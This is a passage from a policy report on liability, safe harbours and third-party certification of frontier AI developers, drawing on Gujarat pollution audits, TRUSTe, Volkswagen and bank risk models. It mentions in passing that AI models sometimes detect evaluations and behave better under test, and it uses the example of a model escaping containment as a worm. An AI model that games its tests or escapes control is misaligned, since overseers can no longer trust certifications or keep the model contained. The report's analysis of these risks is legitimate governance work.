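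5. Due care becomes worthwhile before *y* reaches *L*. A company with assets of exactly *L* would pay at least *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*L* if it remained liable, which is more than *x*\*. Because due care is cheaper by a clear margin, a company with slightly less than *L* will choose it too.

Care rises gradually with wealth under strict liability, while under negligence it rises the same way at first and then jumps to *x*\*. Shavell proves that this also holds for companies that dislike risk.

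The margin in step 5, *p*(*x*\*)*L*, is the expected harm that a careful company no longer pays for, which is $500 million a year in the example. This margin rewards due care, but it also leads careful companies to do too much of the dangerous activity, so lawmakers cannot offer the full reward without accepting that problem.

Ordinary negligence law already offers this reward if courts regard the $300 million precaution as due care. A safe harbour could improve on negligence law by telling the developer in advance what it has to do and by protecting it whatever the cause of the disaster. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci point out that the jump disappears if careless companies pay only for accidents that due care would have prevented. In the example, half the disasters would happen even with the precaution. If courts could identify those and excuse the developer, the precaution would again be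 worthwhile only for a developer with at least $60 billion. A statute that made immunity depend only on the certificate would keep that threshold at $30 billion.

### A minimum standard that leaves liability in place

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci show how lawmakers can strengthen the incentive to take care without a safe harbour. The regulator sets a modest mandatory minimum of care, and a company that meets it can still be liable for negligence. This works because a company that can't pay damages in full is usually tempted by gross rather than slight carelessness. A company that falls just short of due care has paid for most of the precautions and still risks its assets. If the regulator rules out the cheapest and most dangerous options, due care may be the cheapest option left.

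Suppose a developer has $25 billion, and courts regard the $300 million precaution as due care. If the developer does nothing, it expects to pay $250 million a year in damages, which is less than the precaution costs, so it does nothing. Now suppose a regulator requires the weak tests from the first example. Running only the tests costs $100 million and leaves $225 million in expected damages, or $325 million in total. The full precaution costs $300 million and ends the developer's liability, so it takes the precaution. Requiring the tests as a minimum therefore improves safety, whereas granting immunity for running them reduced it.

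The minimum lowers the assets a developer needs from $30 billion to about $22 billion. For a developer with $20 billion, running the tests alone would cost $280 million in total, so the regulator would have to require somewhat more. But it would not have to identify the best level of care. Any minimum works if it lies between *x*\* and the level *xᵣ* at which

*xᵣ* + *p*(*xᵣ*)*y* = *x*\*

which is the point where a company that does only the minimum pays as much as a careful one. The richer the company, the wider this range is.

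Fines for breaking the minimum can also be modest, because liability already provides part of the incentive to comply. Doing nothing costs the developer with $25 billion only $50 million a year less than taking the full precaution, so an expected fine of slightly more than that is enough to make it take the full precaution, even though the tests alone cost $100 million.

The result usually requires a negligence rule. If the same developer were strictly liable, the full precaution would cost it $425 million a year, including expected damages, and the tests alone would cost $325 million, so it would only run the tests. Under strict liability, a minimum leads to the best level of care only if precautions shrink the disaster enough that a careful company could pay for the damage.

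Suppose a developer has $35 billion and faces a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that would bankrupt it. For $300 million a year, it can buy an emergency system that would limit the damage to $10 billion but wouldn't make the disaster less likely. It expects to pay a total of $400 million a year with the system and $350 million without it, so it declines. Now suppose a regulator requires at least a basic version, which costs $100 million a year and limits the damage to $80 billion. A disaster would still bankrupt a developer with only the basic version, so its expected cost without the full system rises to $450 million, and it buys the full system.

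De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci use ships to explain which precautions most need a regulatory minimum. Radar makes a shipwreck less likely, while lifeboats save passengers after one. If any wreck would bankrupt the owner, he has some financial reason to install radar but none to carry lifeboats. When he has enough to lose, the regulator can require only the lifeboats and leave the radar to negligence law. For AI developers, the equivalent of lifeboats would be measures to limit a disaster already under way, such as a way to shut down every copy of an escaped model.

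The model is also limited by its assumption that companies know what courts will demand and can afford the precautions. Companies differ in wealth and in the risks they create, so a single minimum may lead only some to take due care. The minimum may not work when slight carelessness is profitable, for instance because the harm is spread so thinly that no victim bothers to sue. As under any negligence rule, companies will also do too much of the risky activity.

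### Do regulators judge risk better than courts?

The most common argument for a safe harbour is that regulators are better than juries at deciding how much safety is enough. If a regulator has already chosen the right precautions, a court that demands more will only make products more expensive or drive them off the market. *The Case for a "Strong" Regulatory Compliance Defense* (Ausness, 1996) draws on two prominent advocates of this view, the lawyer Peter Huber and the economist Kip Viscusi. Huber argued that agencies can compare the risks of different products, while juries have little ability to choose between risks. Viscusi worried that a court sees only one case at a time, usually involving a badly injured person, and so may miss the wider costs of extra safety.

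Ausness adds that agency regulation costs less than the tort system. A RAND study from the mid-1980s estimated that the American tort system spent $16 billion to $19 billion a year to deliver $14 billion to $16 billion in compensation. The federal agencies for drugs, road safety and consumer products together cost less than $700 million. The comparison is rough because, as Ausness acknowledges, much of the tort spending came from car accidents, falls and medical malpractice. The cost argument is also weak for catastrophes, which should produce few lawsuits.

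*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) formalises the argument. In its model, some companies need an extra precaution and others are safe without it, but courts sometimes confuse the two. The fear of a mistaken verdict keeps some safe companies from operating. This matters most when an activity is worth more to the public than to the company and the government cannot subsidise it. A sufficiently accurate regulator can help by examining companies beforehand and limiting the damages owed by those it judges safe.

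But the regulator also makes mistakes, so it will clear some dangerous companies. Full immunity is the best policy only if those companies' activity would benefit society even without the precaution, which is a demanding condition. Otherwise, the regulator's approval should reduce damages but not eliminate them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that immunity might suit vaccines but not aircraft.

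The AI service in the example would fail this test if it were worth only the $700 million a year it earns, because without precautions it causes $1 billion a year in expected harm. It would pass if it also gave the public more than $300 million a year in benefits that nobody paid for. If companies received the full benefit of their activity, strict liability for the whole harm would produce the best outcome in this model without any regulator. The model also assumes that companies can pay whatever they owe, so it is of little use for the largest disasters.

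The arguments from expertise compare a regulator's judgment with a court's, but the regulator writes the standard before the accident, perhaps years before, while the court can consider what the developer knew at the time of the accident. This delay matters more for AI than for a product that changes slowly.

A good safe-harbour standard can become weak as the technology advances. Suppose the certificate required the right precaution when the regulator wrote the standard, but two years later more capable models have raised the chance of disaster to 1.5 per cent a year even with that precaution. A new precaution would cost another $500 million a year and cut the chance to 0.5 per cent, preventing $1 billion of expected harm a year. A strictly liable developer with $100 billion would buy it, but a certified developer wouldn't, because it would owe nothing if the disaster happened.

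Ausness partly anticipates this problem by letting victims challenge obsolete or inadequate standards. If the court asks whether the standard was still adequate on the day of the accident, a developer has some reason to go beyond it. But victims would have to show what better precautions existed, and the company would hold much of that evidence. The exception also makes the safe harbour less certain, and therefore less attractive to developers.

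### Does uncertain liability make companies too careful?

Uncertainty about what courts will demand can lead a developer to spend too much on safety. A safe harbour would prevent this waste by defining how much is enough. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) finds that, under negligence, such uncertainty can lead to either too much spending on safety or too little.

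In their model, a company keeps adding care until the cost of a little more equals the benefit:

*C*′(*x*) = −*A*′(*x*)*R*(*x*) + *A*(*x*)*q*(*x*)

Here *C*(*x*) is the cost of care, *A*(*x*) is the expected harm and *R*(*x*) is the chance that a court will find the company's care inadequate. The first term on the right is the benefit of causing less harm, which counts only to the extent that the company expects to pay for that harm. The second is the benefit of a better chance in court, and *q*(*x*) is how quickly that chance improves as the company takes more care.

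A company with a fairly good idea of what courts will demand takes too much care, because a little extra greatly improves its chances of avoiding a fine. If it has very little idea, it takes too little care, since extra care hardly affects those chances. The developer with $100 billion can illustrate both cases. It can take no precautions, buy only the $300 million precaution, or buy both that and the $200 million one, which isn't worth its cost.

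| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of losing in court, mild uncertainty | Total expected cost | Chance of losing in court, great uncertainty | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100% | $1 billion | 40% | $400 million |
| First only | $300 million | 50% | $550 million | 30% | $450 million |
| Both | $500 million | 0% | $500 million | 20% | $580 million |

With mild uncertainty, the developer buys both precautions, which is more than society needs. With great uncertainty, it buys neither.

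Kolstad and colleagues expected great uncertainty with new technologies, such as genetic engineering in 1987, and mild uncertainty with car accidents, where courts had long experience. AI is currently much closer to the genetic engineering example, since few precedents exist on how careful a developer must be. Uncertainty about liability may therefore be making developers too careless, at least where they consider only the cost of damages.

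Their remedy for too little care is a mandatory minimum standard of care in addition to liability. Companies then know that courts will demand at least the minimum, so they expect stricter verdicts and take more care. The best minimum is below the level of care society wants, because liability provides the rest of the incentive. But if companies are already too careful, the minimum adds to the wasted effort.

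D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, also find that lawmakers may do best by combining negligence with a safety standard set below due care, but for a different reason. They study accidents in which damages cannot fully compensate the victims, as with death or serious injury, and victims can influence their own exposure. This combination fits how the common law treats breach and compliance.

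A safe harbour could also resolve uncertainty in either direction if the regulator knew the right level of care. In the table, a certificate for the first precaution alone would cost $300 million and end the developer's liability, making it the cheapest choice in both cases. But when a technology is so new that courts don't know what to demand, regulators may not know what to certify either. The developer would then be certain of the standard, but the standard could be wrong from the start or soon become wrong.

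### Certification in exchange for immunity

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a safe harbour designed to keep up with the technology. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A private body could withdraw protection from a developer that broke the body's standards, and the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence.

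The immunity would protect a developer whose model helped a terrorist build a weapon, if the developer had been no more than ordinarily careless. It would not apply to the escaped worm in this report's opening example, because the developer's own researchers were running the test.

Ball argues that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, and an electricity company isn't liable for everything its customers do with its power. Developers of something as general as intelligence could face claims over almost any human activity. Ball also worries that victims would sue the richest company involved instead of the most culpable one, and that a single bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

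The comparison with telephones is weakest for catastrophic misuse. An AI model might give a bomb-maker expertise, whereas a phone company provides only a connection. The developer can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or monitor for them, while a phone company would have to listen to everyone's calls. Ball accepts that developers are often better placed than the police to prevent large-scale misuse, and that a sound system must make developers bear some of the costs of that misuse. Under the proposal, a certified developer would owe nothing for ordinary carelessness, so most of the pressure to prevent misuse would have to come from the private standards.

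Ball relies on competition to keep standards up to date. Government agencies adopt new technology slowly and often lack money, whereas private bodies could use AI to write tests and monitor developers. They would certify whole companies instead of individual models, which Ball notes can change almost every week. These features would probably shorten the delay in updating standards but not remove it. The developer will often be the first to learn of a new danger, and the immunity removes much of its financial reason to act before the standard changes. The exception for gross negligence would help only if ignoring the danger was serious enough to qualify.

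Competition could also lead developers to choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer that body certified should lose its immunity. A developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, since another client's disaster could expose it to lawsuits. But the commission may find it hard to revoke the licence of a body that had certified most of the leading developers, because that would expose them all at once, including those that had done nothing wrong. And if revocation removed immunity only for later harms, the developer that caused the disaster would still owe its victims nothing.

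Ball offers an optional change that would matter more for tail risks. The immunity could stop at a threshold such as $500 million of property damage, above which the developer would have only a rebuttable presumption of care, or no protection at all. This is nearly the reverse of SB 3444 in Illinois, which would protect developers only when the harm was very large. With no protection above the threshold, a developer would get the certainty it wants about liability for everyday misuse and still have a reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster that the standard overlooked.

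## Do companies game the standards they are certified against?

Companies do game certification standards, especially when they choose and pay the certifier or supply the measurements themselves. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired by factories falsely reported 29 per cent of pollution readings as within the legal limit. A safe harbour based on such certificates would protect companies that had never met the standard. Companies can also game penalties for harm, though less easily when the harm is huge and investigators can trace it.

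Suppose lawmakers want a certificate to guarantee the $300 million precaution from the earlier example, which halves the chance of a $100 billion disaster. It could fail to do so in four ways:

- The developer meets the letter of a test. It strengthens its containment against the attacks on the certifier's list, and other attacks still work.
- The developer chooses a lenient certifier, which approves a cheap imitation of the precaution.
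- The developer keeps a compliance programme for show. It has a safety committee and a thick manual, but the committee never delays a release.
- The standard omits the danger that matters. The certifier checks whether outsiders could steal the model and never asks whether the model could release a worm.

Ball's proposal would withdraw immunity from a developer that had been deceitful, but a developer that picked a lenient certifier or followed a standard with a loophole may not have deceived anyone.

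### Choosing a lenient certifier

The best evidence on who should hire the auditor comes from Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to commission a yearly audit since 1996. The plants chose and paid their auditors, subject to several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licences for filing false reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, which means that many auditors cannot have been taking all the readings.

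Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

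Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. Repeat measurements found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the reported readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution when the plant wasn't paying them. This suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

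The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, although a few extremely dirty plants account for part of that drop. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. More honest audits helped because the regulator was willing to punish the violations they revealed.

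The experiment tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped. Pollution is also much easier to re-measure than the risk of an AI disaster. A second engineer can check a reading by sampling the same chimney, but there is no similar way to check an estimate that a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

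When companies can choose between certifiers, a strict one may struggle to find customers. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared two privacy seals that websites could buy. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Edelman checked about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, which automatically tested websites for junk mail, spyware and scams.

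Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without one. Only 3 of the 287 sites with a BBBOnLine seal were untrustworthy, but that sample is too small to show that the seal identified safer sites. BBBOnLine listed 631 certificates in all and later stopped accepting applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. TRUSTe had more than 1,500 certified sites in January 2006.

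Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution. The comparison also doesn't show that getting a seal made any site worse. More likely, untrustworthy sites had more to gain from looking trustworthy, and TRUSTe didn't screen them out. None of the sites that held its seal in January 1998 later turned out to be untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of those that held it in January 2006 were. The 2006 figure includes less popular sites.

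### Empty programmes and missing dangers

TRUSTe's standard also left out much of what users cared about. A site had to have a privacy policy and certify its own practices, but the rules didn't limit how much email it could send or ban spyware in its downloads. Testers who gave an email address to one certified site received 485 messages a week.

Gratis Internet, a company that offered free gifts online, promised in its written policy not to sell users' information. TRUSTe investigated it in 2004 after complaints and found nothing wrong, but a lawsuit by New York's Attorney General later revealed that it had sold the details of 7.2 million users. According to Edelman, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints about its members from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

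TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every site had to change its policies, practices or website before it was certified. That may be true, but a site could rewrite its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails. Failed applications and required changes measure how much work the certifier did, but they don't show whether certified sites were safer.

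A frontier developer's safety plan could have the same problem. Under SB 3444, the Illinois immunity bill, the developer would set its own risk thresholds, so it could follow its plan exactly and still run a dangerous test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could also miss the most consequential risks and protect AI companies more than the public.

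### Passing a test and defeating its purpose

Volkswagen is the best-known case of a company that passed a test while defeating its purpose. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing software that could detect an official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Researchers had exposed the gap by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, which the official test didn't do.

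A company can also defeat the purpose of a rule without outright fraud. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so they can absorb losses. From 2007, an international agreement called Basel II let banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and hold less capital against loans that looked safer. Supervisors had to approve each model first.

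Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied this change in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the models gradually, so a firm could have one loan for which the estimate determined the bank's capital requirement and another, from a different bank, for which it didn't. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that didn't.

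The estimates were also too low compared with actual defaults. If regulators had used real default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, or 76 per cent more than they had to hold. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. Banks that were short of capital underestimated defaults more, and the gap between capital requirements and losses was wider where the rules gave banks more discretion.

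Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of explicit manipulation. The banks did not significantly change a borrower's estimate when an existing loan moved to the new system, but their models performed worse on loans made after the reform. A bank may have had less reason to record bad news about a borrower once doing so would cost it money.

Supervisors could at least compare the banks' estimates with defaults every year. If an AI developer estimates that its yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, decades could pass without evidence that the developer was wrong.

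AI models can also defeat a test without anyone programming them to do it. They sometimes detect that they are being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a certificate based on that test is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use.

### Legal protection or only a certificate?

None of these cases involved a true compliance safe harbour, because no certificate freed a company from paying for harm. The benefits of certification ranged from a logo to a lower regulatory requirement.

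| Case | What the company gained | Legal protection? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | A clean report gave the regulator less reason to act | No formal immunity | Lenient certifier |
| TRUSTe seal | A logo to show customers | None | Empty programme, danger omitted |
| German banks' risk models | Lower capital requirements | A regulatory concession, not protection from liability | Approved models understated risk |
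| Volkswagen | Permission to sell its cars | None against penalties for cheating | Test passed, purpose defeated |

Volkswagen's certificates didn't save it. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

Companies gamed these standards for smaller legal rewards than immunity, so they would probably have more reason to game a standard that offered immunity. Immunity is also worth most to the most dangerous company. Suppose two developers are each strictly liable for any $100 billion disaster they cause and could pay the damages in full. One has a 1 per cent chance of causing such a disaster each year, the other 0.1 per cent. A certificate costs $200 million a year and brings full immunity but does not reduce the risk. It saves the riskier developer $1 billion a year in expected damages, so that developer buys one. The safer developer would save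 only $100 million, so it stays uncertified and liable.

A mandatory certificate would prevent this sorting, because both developers would need one. But the first developer would still have more reason than the second to look for a lenient certifier.

### Who would certify AI developers?

Under most current proposals, AI developers would choose and pay their own IVO. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that this would repeat the mistake that discredited credit-rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis. Companies shopped for the agency that would rate their securities most favourably, and the agencies competed for their business. Weil, a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, expects the same competition to lower IVOs' standards. Weil also argues that a liability shield would worsen the problem by leading developers to do only what earns the shield.

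Supporters of IVOs would have the government revoke the licences of lenient ones. Weil replies that this requires a public body expert enough to check the certifiers' judgements and independent enough to resist powerful companies, and that a government with such a body would have much less need for private certifiers. This is a good objection, but it goes a little too far, because the public body may need to repeat only some of the certifiers' work. In Gujarat, checking a fifth of the readings was part of a package that greatly improved the reports.

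Manufacturers also pay for product tests by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil thinks this works because the buyers of a product are usually the people it could hurt, so they want an honest test. But the victims of an escaped worm may never have been the developer's customers, and if so, they can't put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy.

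Even organisations that want to be independent depend on developers for access and sometimes for resources. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the evaluator METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This doesn't show that METR was lenient, but if OpenAI had refused to provide the credits, an evaluator without that much money of its own could not have done the same investigation.

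The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote an independence standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that the standard doesn't cover past consulting work or pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating a much better-paid job with the developer whose model they are testing. Evaluators may also worry that they will lose access to the next model if they write a harsh report, and rules about past payments don't remove that pressure.

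The White House accord leaves similar questions open. Desai (2026), the CEO of Schellman, asks in *Fortune* who will audit the auditors that the six companies have promised to hire. Schellman sells AI assurance services, so it could benefit from accreditation rules that favour established auditors.

The nonprofit Fathom, which turned Ball's proposal into model legislation, responds to some of these criticisms. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the developer, the tester and the body that sets the standard are separate. Government would license the IVOs and impose rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. IVOs would test the models themselves instead of checking the developer's paperwork. Fathom criticises OpenAI's proposal for letting developers hire their own auditors without these protections.

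These rules would make empty compliance programmes harder to maintain, but an IVO that needs repeat business could still set an easy test. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* claims that competition between IVOs would create a "race to the top". That could happen if developers wanted a seal that sceptical customers and insurers trusted. If they mainly wanted protection from lawsuits, which Fathom lists as a possible incentive, the cheapest valid certificate would be enough. BBBOnLine's experience is not encouraging, but it is only one case.

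Fathom's position is now closer to its critics'. It now thinks verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks, and that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary certification. A certifier would have much less reason to please developers if they couldn't avoid or replace it.

California will have to make some of these choices soon. Its SB 813, which appears above as a failed bill, became law in amended form in September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes criteria for designating IVOs but does not mention a liability shield. According to Stan, the state has until January 2028 to certify the first IVOs.

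Advocates of frontier AI auditing share many of Weil's concerns, and Weil contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper proposes compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. It calls for urgent work on alternatives to having developers pay their auditors, but does not settle on one.

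The paper describes four levels of assurance, and current practice reaches only the first, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Independence alone would not let an auditor detect a developer's equivalent of Volkswagen's software. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

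### Do penalties for harm escape gaming?

Companies can game a penalty for harm even when the harm clearly happened. A company pays only if a court links the harm to it, and it can invest in preventing the court from making that link.

Return to the developer that can pay for the whole $100 billion disaster and is strictly liable. Suppose it could spend $100 million a year on lawyers, experts and complicated contracts, and that this would halve its chance of having to pay. Its total expected costs would be:

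- $1 billion a year if it does nothing
- $800 million if it takes only the $300 million precaution
- $600 million if it buys only the legal protection
- $650 million if it buys both.

The developer buys the legal protection and skips the precaution. The disaster stays just as likely, and victims expect to recover half as much.

Developers have the most room for this kind of defence when they dispute causation. A developer could blame other developers if a terrorist used several models, or blame a business that had modified the model. These arguments are weaker when investigators find the developer's own model running on the wrecked machines.

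Contracts offer less protection against a catastrophe. A developer can limit what its customers may claim and require them to reimburse it when other people sue. But the owners of the wrecked machines may never have agreed to the developer's terms, in which case those terms don't stop them from suing. And a customer with only $1 billion can reimburse at most 1 per cent of a $100 billion disaster. Moving the dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets, as discussed earlier, is a more serious threat.

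Thresholds in a statute create a third opportunity. Suppose developers are strictly liable only for harm above $1 billion and pay for smaller accidents only if they were careless. A careful developer whose model causes $1.1 billion of damage owes the full amount. If its experts persuade the court that the damage was $950 million, it owes nothing. The Future of Life Institute's model bill adds up losses over 12 months, which would stop a developer from dividing the harm into separate incidents, but the two sides could still argue about the total.

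SB 3444 would reverse this incentive. A careless developer that had caused about $950 million in damage would want to prove that the true figure was over $1 billion so it could claim immunity.

Thresholds matter little for the worst disasters, since accounting can't make $50 billion of damage look like $900 million. Penalties for harm are therefore hardest to game when the disaster is very large, the cause is traceable and the developer itself can afford the penalty. The victims' lawyers also have a strong incentive to find evidence against the developer, whereas a certifier that depends on the developer's fees may prefer not to look. But a court can uncover a trick only after the disaster, when a good certifier could have caught it earlier.

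### What reduces gaming?

The Gujarat experiment suggests assigning auditors to companies. A government agency could randomly assign each developer a licensed IVO, so that no IVO could win a client by promising an easy review. But there may be few IVOs (Connecticut's pilot allows up to five), and each would expect to review the same few developers again. Random assignment would therefore need strict rules on job offers and future access.

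Developers could pay into a common fund that pays the independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy framework includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle accreditation, funding and independence. The fee has to cover the cost of a real evaluation, because in Gujarat cheap audits were a sign that auditors weren't taking the measurements.

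Re-inspection gives an IVO a reason to do its work properly. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from one developer, and would lose its licence, and with it a business worth $50 million, if it were found to have approved that developer too easily. If only a disaster with a 1 per cent yearly chance would reveal this, the IVO's expected loss is $500,000 a year, far less than the fee. If a second team re-examines a fifth of the IVO's approvals and would always detect the lenient one, the expected loss is $10 million a year, twice the fee.

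Edelman also suggests making certifiers liable when they are negligent. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Liability would help with moderate harms, but the IVO in the example could pay only $50 million towards a $100 billion disaster. Lawmakers could instead fine it before anyone is hurt, for careless approvals that re-inspection uncovers. Weil would go further and replace certifiers with insurers, because insurers would have to pay claims if they misjudged the risk.

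Duflo and colleagues point out that these measures reinforce one another. If companies can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks their work. A company can pay an assigned auditor on the side if nobody checks the auditor's work.

Honest auditing helps much less with a danger that the standard leaves out, because an auditor can follow an incomplete checklist perfectly and still miss it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors choose their own measures and widen an audit when new problems appear. That would help if the auditor thinks of the danger before the developer's model causes harm.

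## Do managers act on rare, very large losses?

Managers may do little to prevent a rare, very large loss, even when their company could pay for it. They may leave before it happens, and years without an accident can make the danger look smaller than it is. A cautious developer can also lose its lead over competitors. Some AI leaders think the danger is slight, and others are building AI even though they think it could kill everyone. Putting executives' own money at risk should help with the problem of short tenure, but there is little evidence that it prevents catastrophes.

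More developers may now be able to pay for a disaster than earlier figures suggested. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (An S-1 is the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public.) The remaining money would cover the $100 billion disaster in the earlier example. It also makes Anthropic look much less likely to go bankrupt than its operating loss alone implied, despite its large spending commitments.

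### Managers decide and shareholders pay

The economic models described so far treat a company as a single decision-maker, but in practice managers choose the precautions and shareholders bear most of the penalty. Trout cites a large body of sociological research finding that managers often resist safety spending when it conflicts with profits. John Downer, whose book on catastrophic technologies Trout quotes, blames short time frames. Managers hold a post for a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so it is hard to make anyone accountable for preventing a very rare accident.

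The $300 million precaution that cuts the yearly chance of the disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent saves shareholders $500 million a year in expected damages, so they should want it. But suppose the manager who decides will stay for five years and gets a bonus of 0.1 per cent of each year's profit. The precaution would reduce that bonus by $300,000 a year, or $1.5 million in total. A disaster would cost the manager $20 million in unpaid shares and future salary. Over five years, the precaution lowers the chance of that loss from 4.9 to 2.5 per cent, which is worth only about $485,000 to the manager, so one who thinks only about money will refuse it.

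A larger fine doesn't give the manager more reason to take the precaution. If the penalty rose to $200 billion and the company could pay it, the precaution would be worth $1 billion a year to the shareholders, but the manager would still have only $20 million to lose.

The shareholders could change the bonus, but most own small stakes and have little reason to study a developer's containment measures. Those who plan to sell soon can hope that someone else will own the shares when the disaster happens. In theory, today's owners would lose money too, because the share price should fall as soon as a company takes on more risk, but this works only if investors can see the risk.

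Short tenure is probably less of a problem at founder-controlled developers. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely run the company indefinitely. A founder with billions of dollars in shares also has far more to lose than $20 million. But founders don't make every decision about containment, and a middle manager with a deadline may be much more like the manager in the example.

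### Learning from quiet years

If 100 developers each ran a 1 per cent yearly risk of disaster for ten years, about ten would have a disaster and learn that the danger was real. The other 90 could easily conclude that the warnings were exaggerated and their precautions excessive. People who judge a risk by their own experience will therefore mostly give rare events too little weight, even if they accurately remember what they have seen.

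Trout describes several other biases that affect decisions about rare losses. People may round a very small probability down to zero or greatly exaggerate it. Optimists may know the average risk but believe their own is lower. People also judge an event as more likely if they can easily picture it. Most of the research concerns consumers, who tend to buy too little insurance against rare disasters, but Trout cites evidence of the same biases in corporate managers. Older companies in industries that have already had a catastrophe tend to manage such risks better.

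These biases can make some risks seem larger and others smaller. AI leaders have heard many vivid stories about rogue machines, so they may overestimate that danger and overlook a less dramatic one, such as a gradual failure in software that controls a power grid.

In 1975, before the American nuclear industry had experienced a major accident, Congress required all its operators to help pay compensation after one at any plant. This gave each operator a financial reason to make sure the others were careful. But Trout notes that they created no effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The industry then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their operators.

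This fits the idea that managers respond to accidents more than to the threat of paying for them. But the threat was small, at no more than $5 million per reactor. Three Mile Island also brought a public and regulatory backlash, which gave operators another reason to cooperate.

If managers learn mainly from experience, frequent small penalties may deter them better than rare large ones. A $100 billion penalty with a 1 per cent yearly chance costs a company $1 billion a year on average, the same as 100 fines a year of $10 million each for minor containment failures. A manager who stays five years has a 95 per cent chance of never seeing the large penalty, but would see about 500 of the fines. A company that considers only its average costs would treat the two the same, but the manager probably would not. The fines would make a disaster less likely only if the measures that stop minor failures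 also stop major ones, which is the idea behind penalties for near misses.

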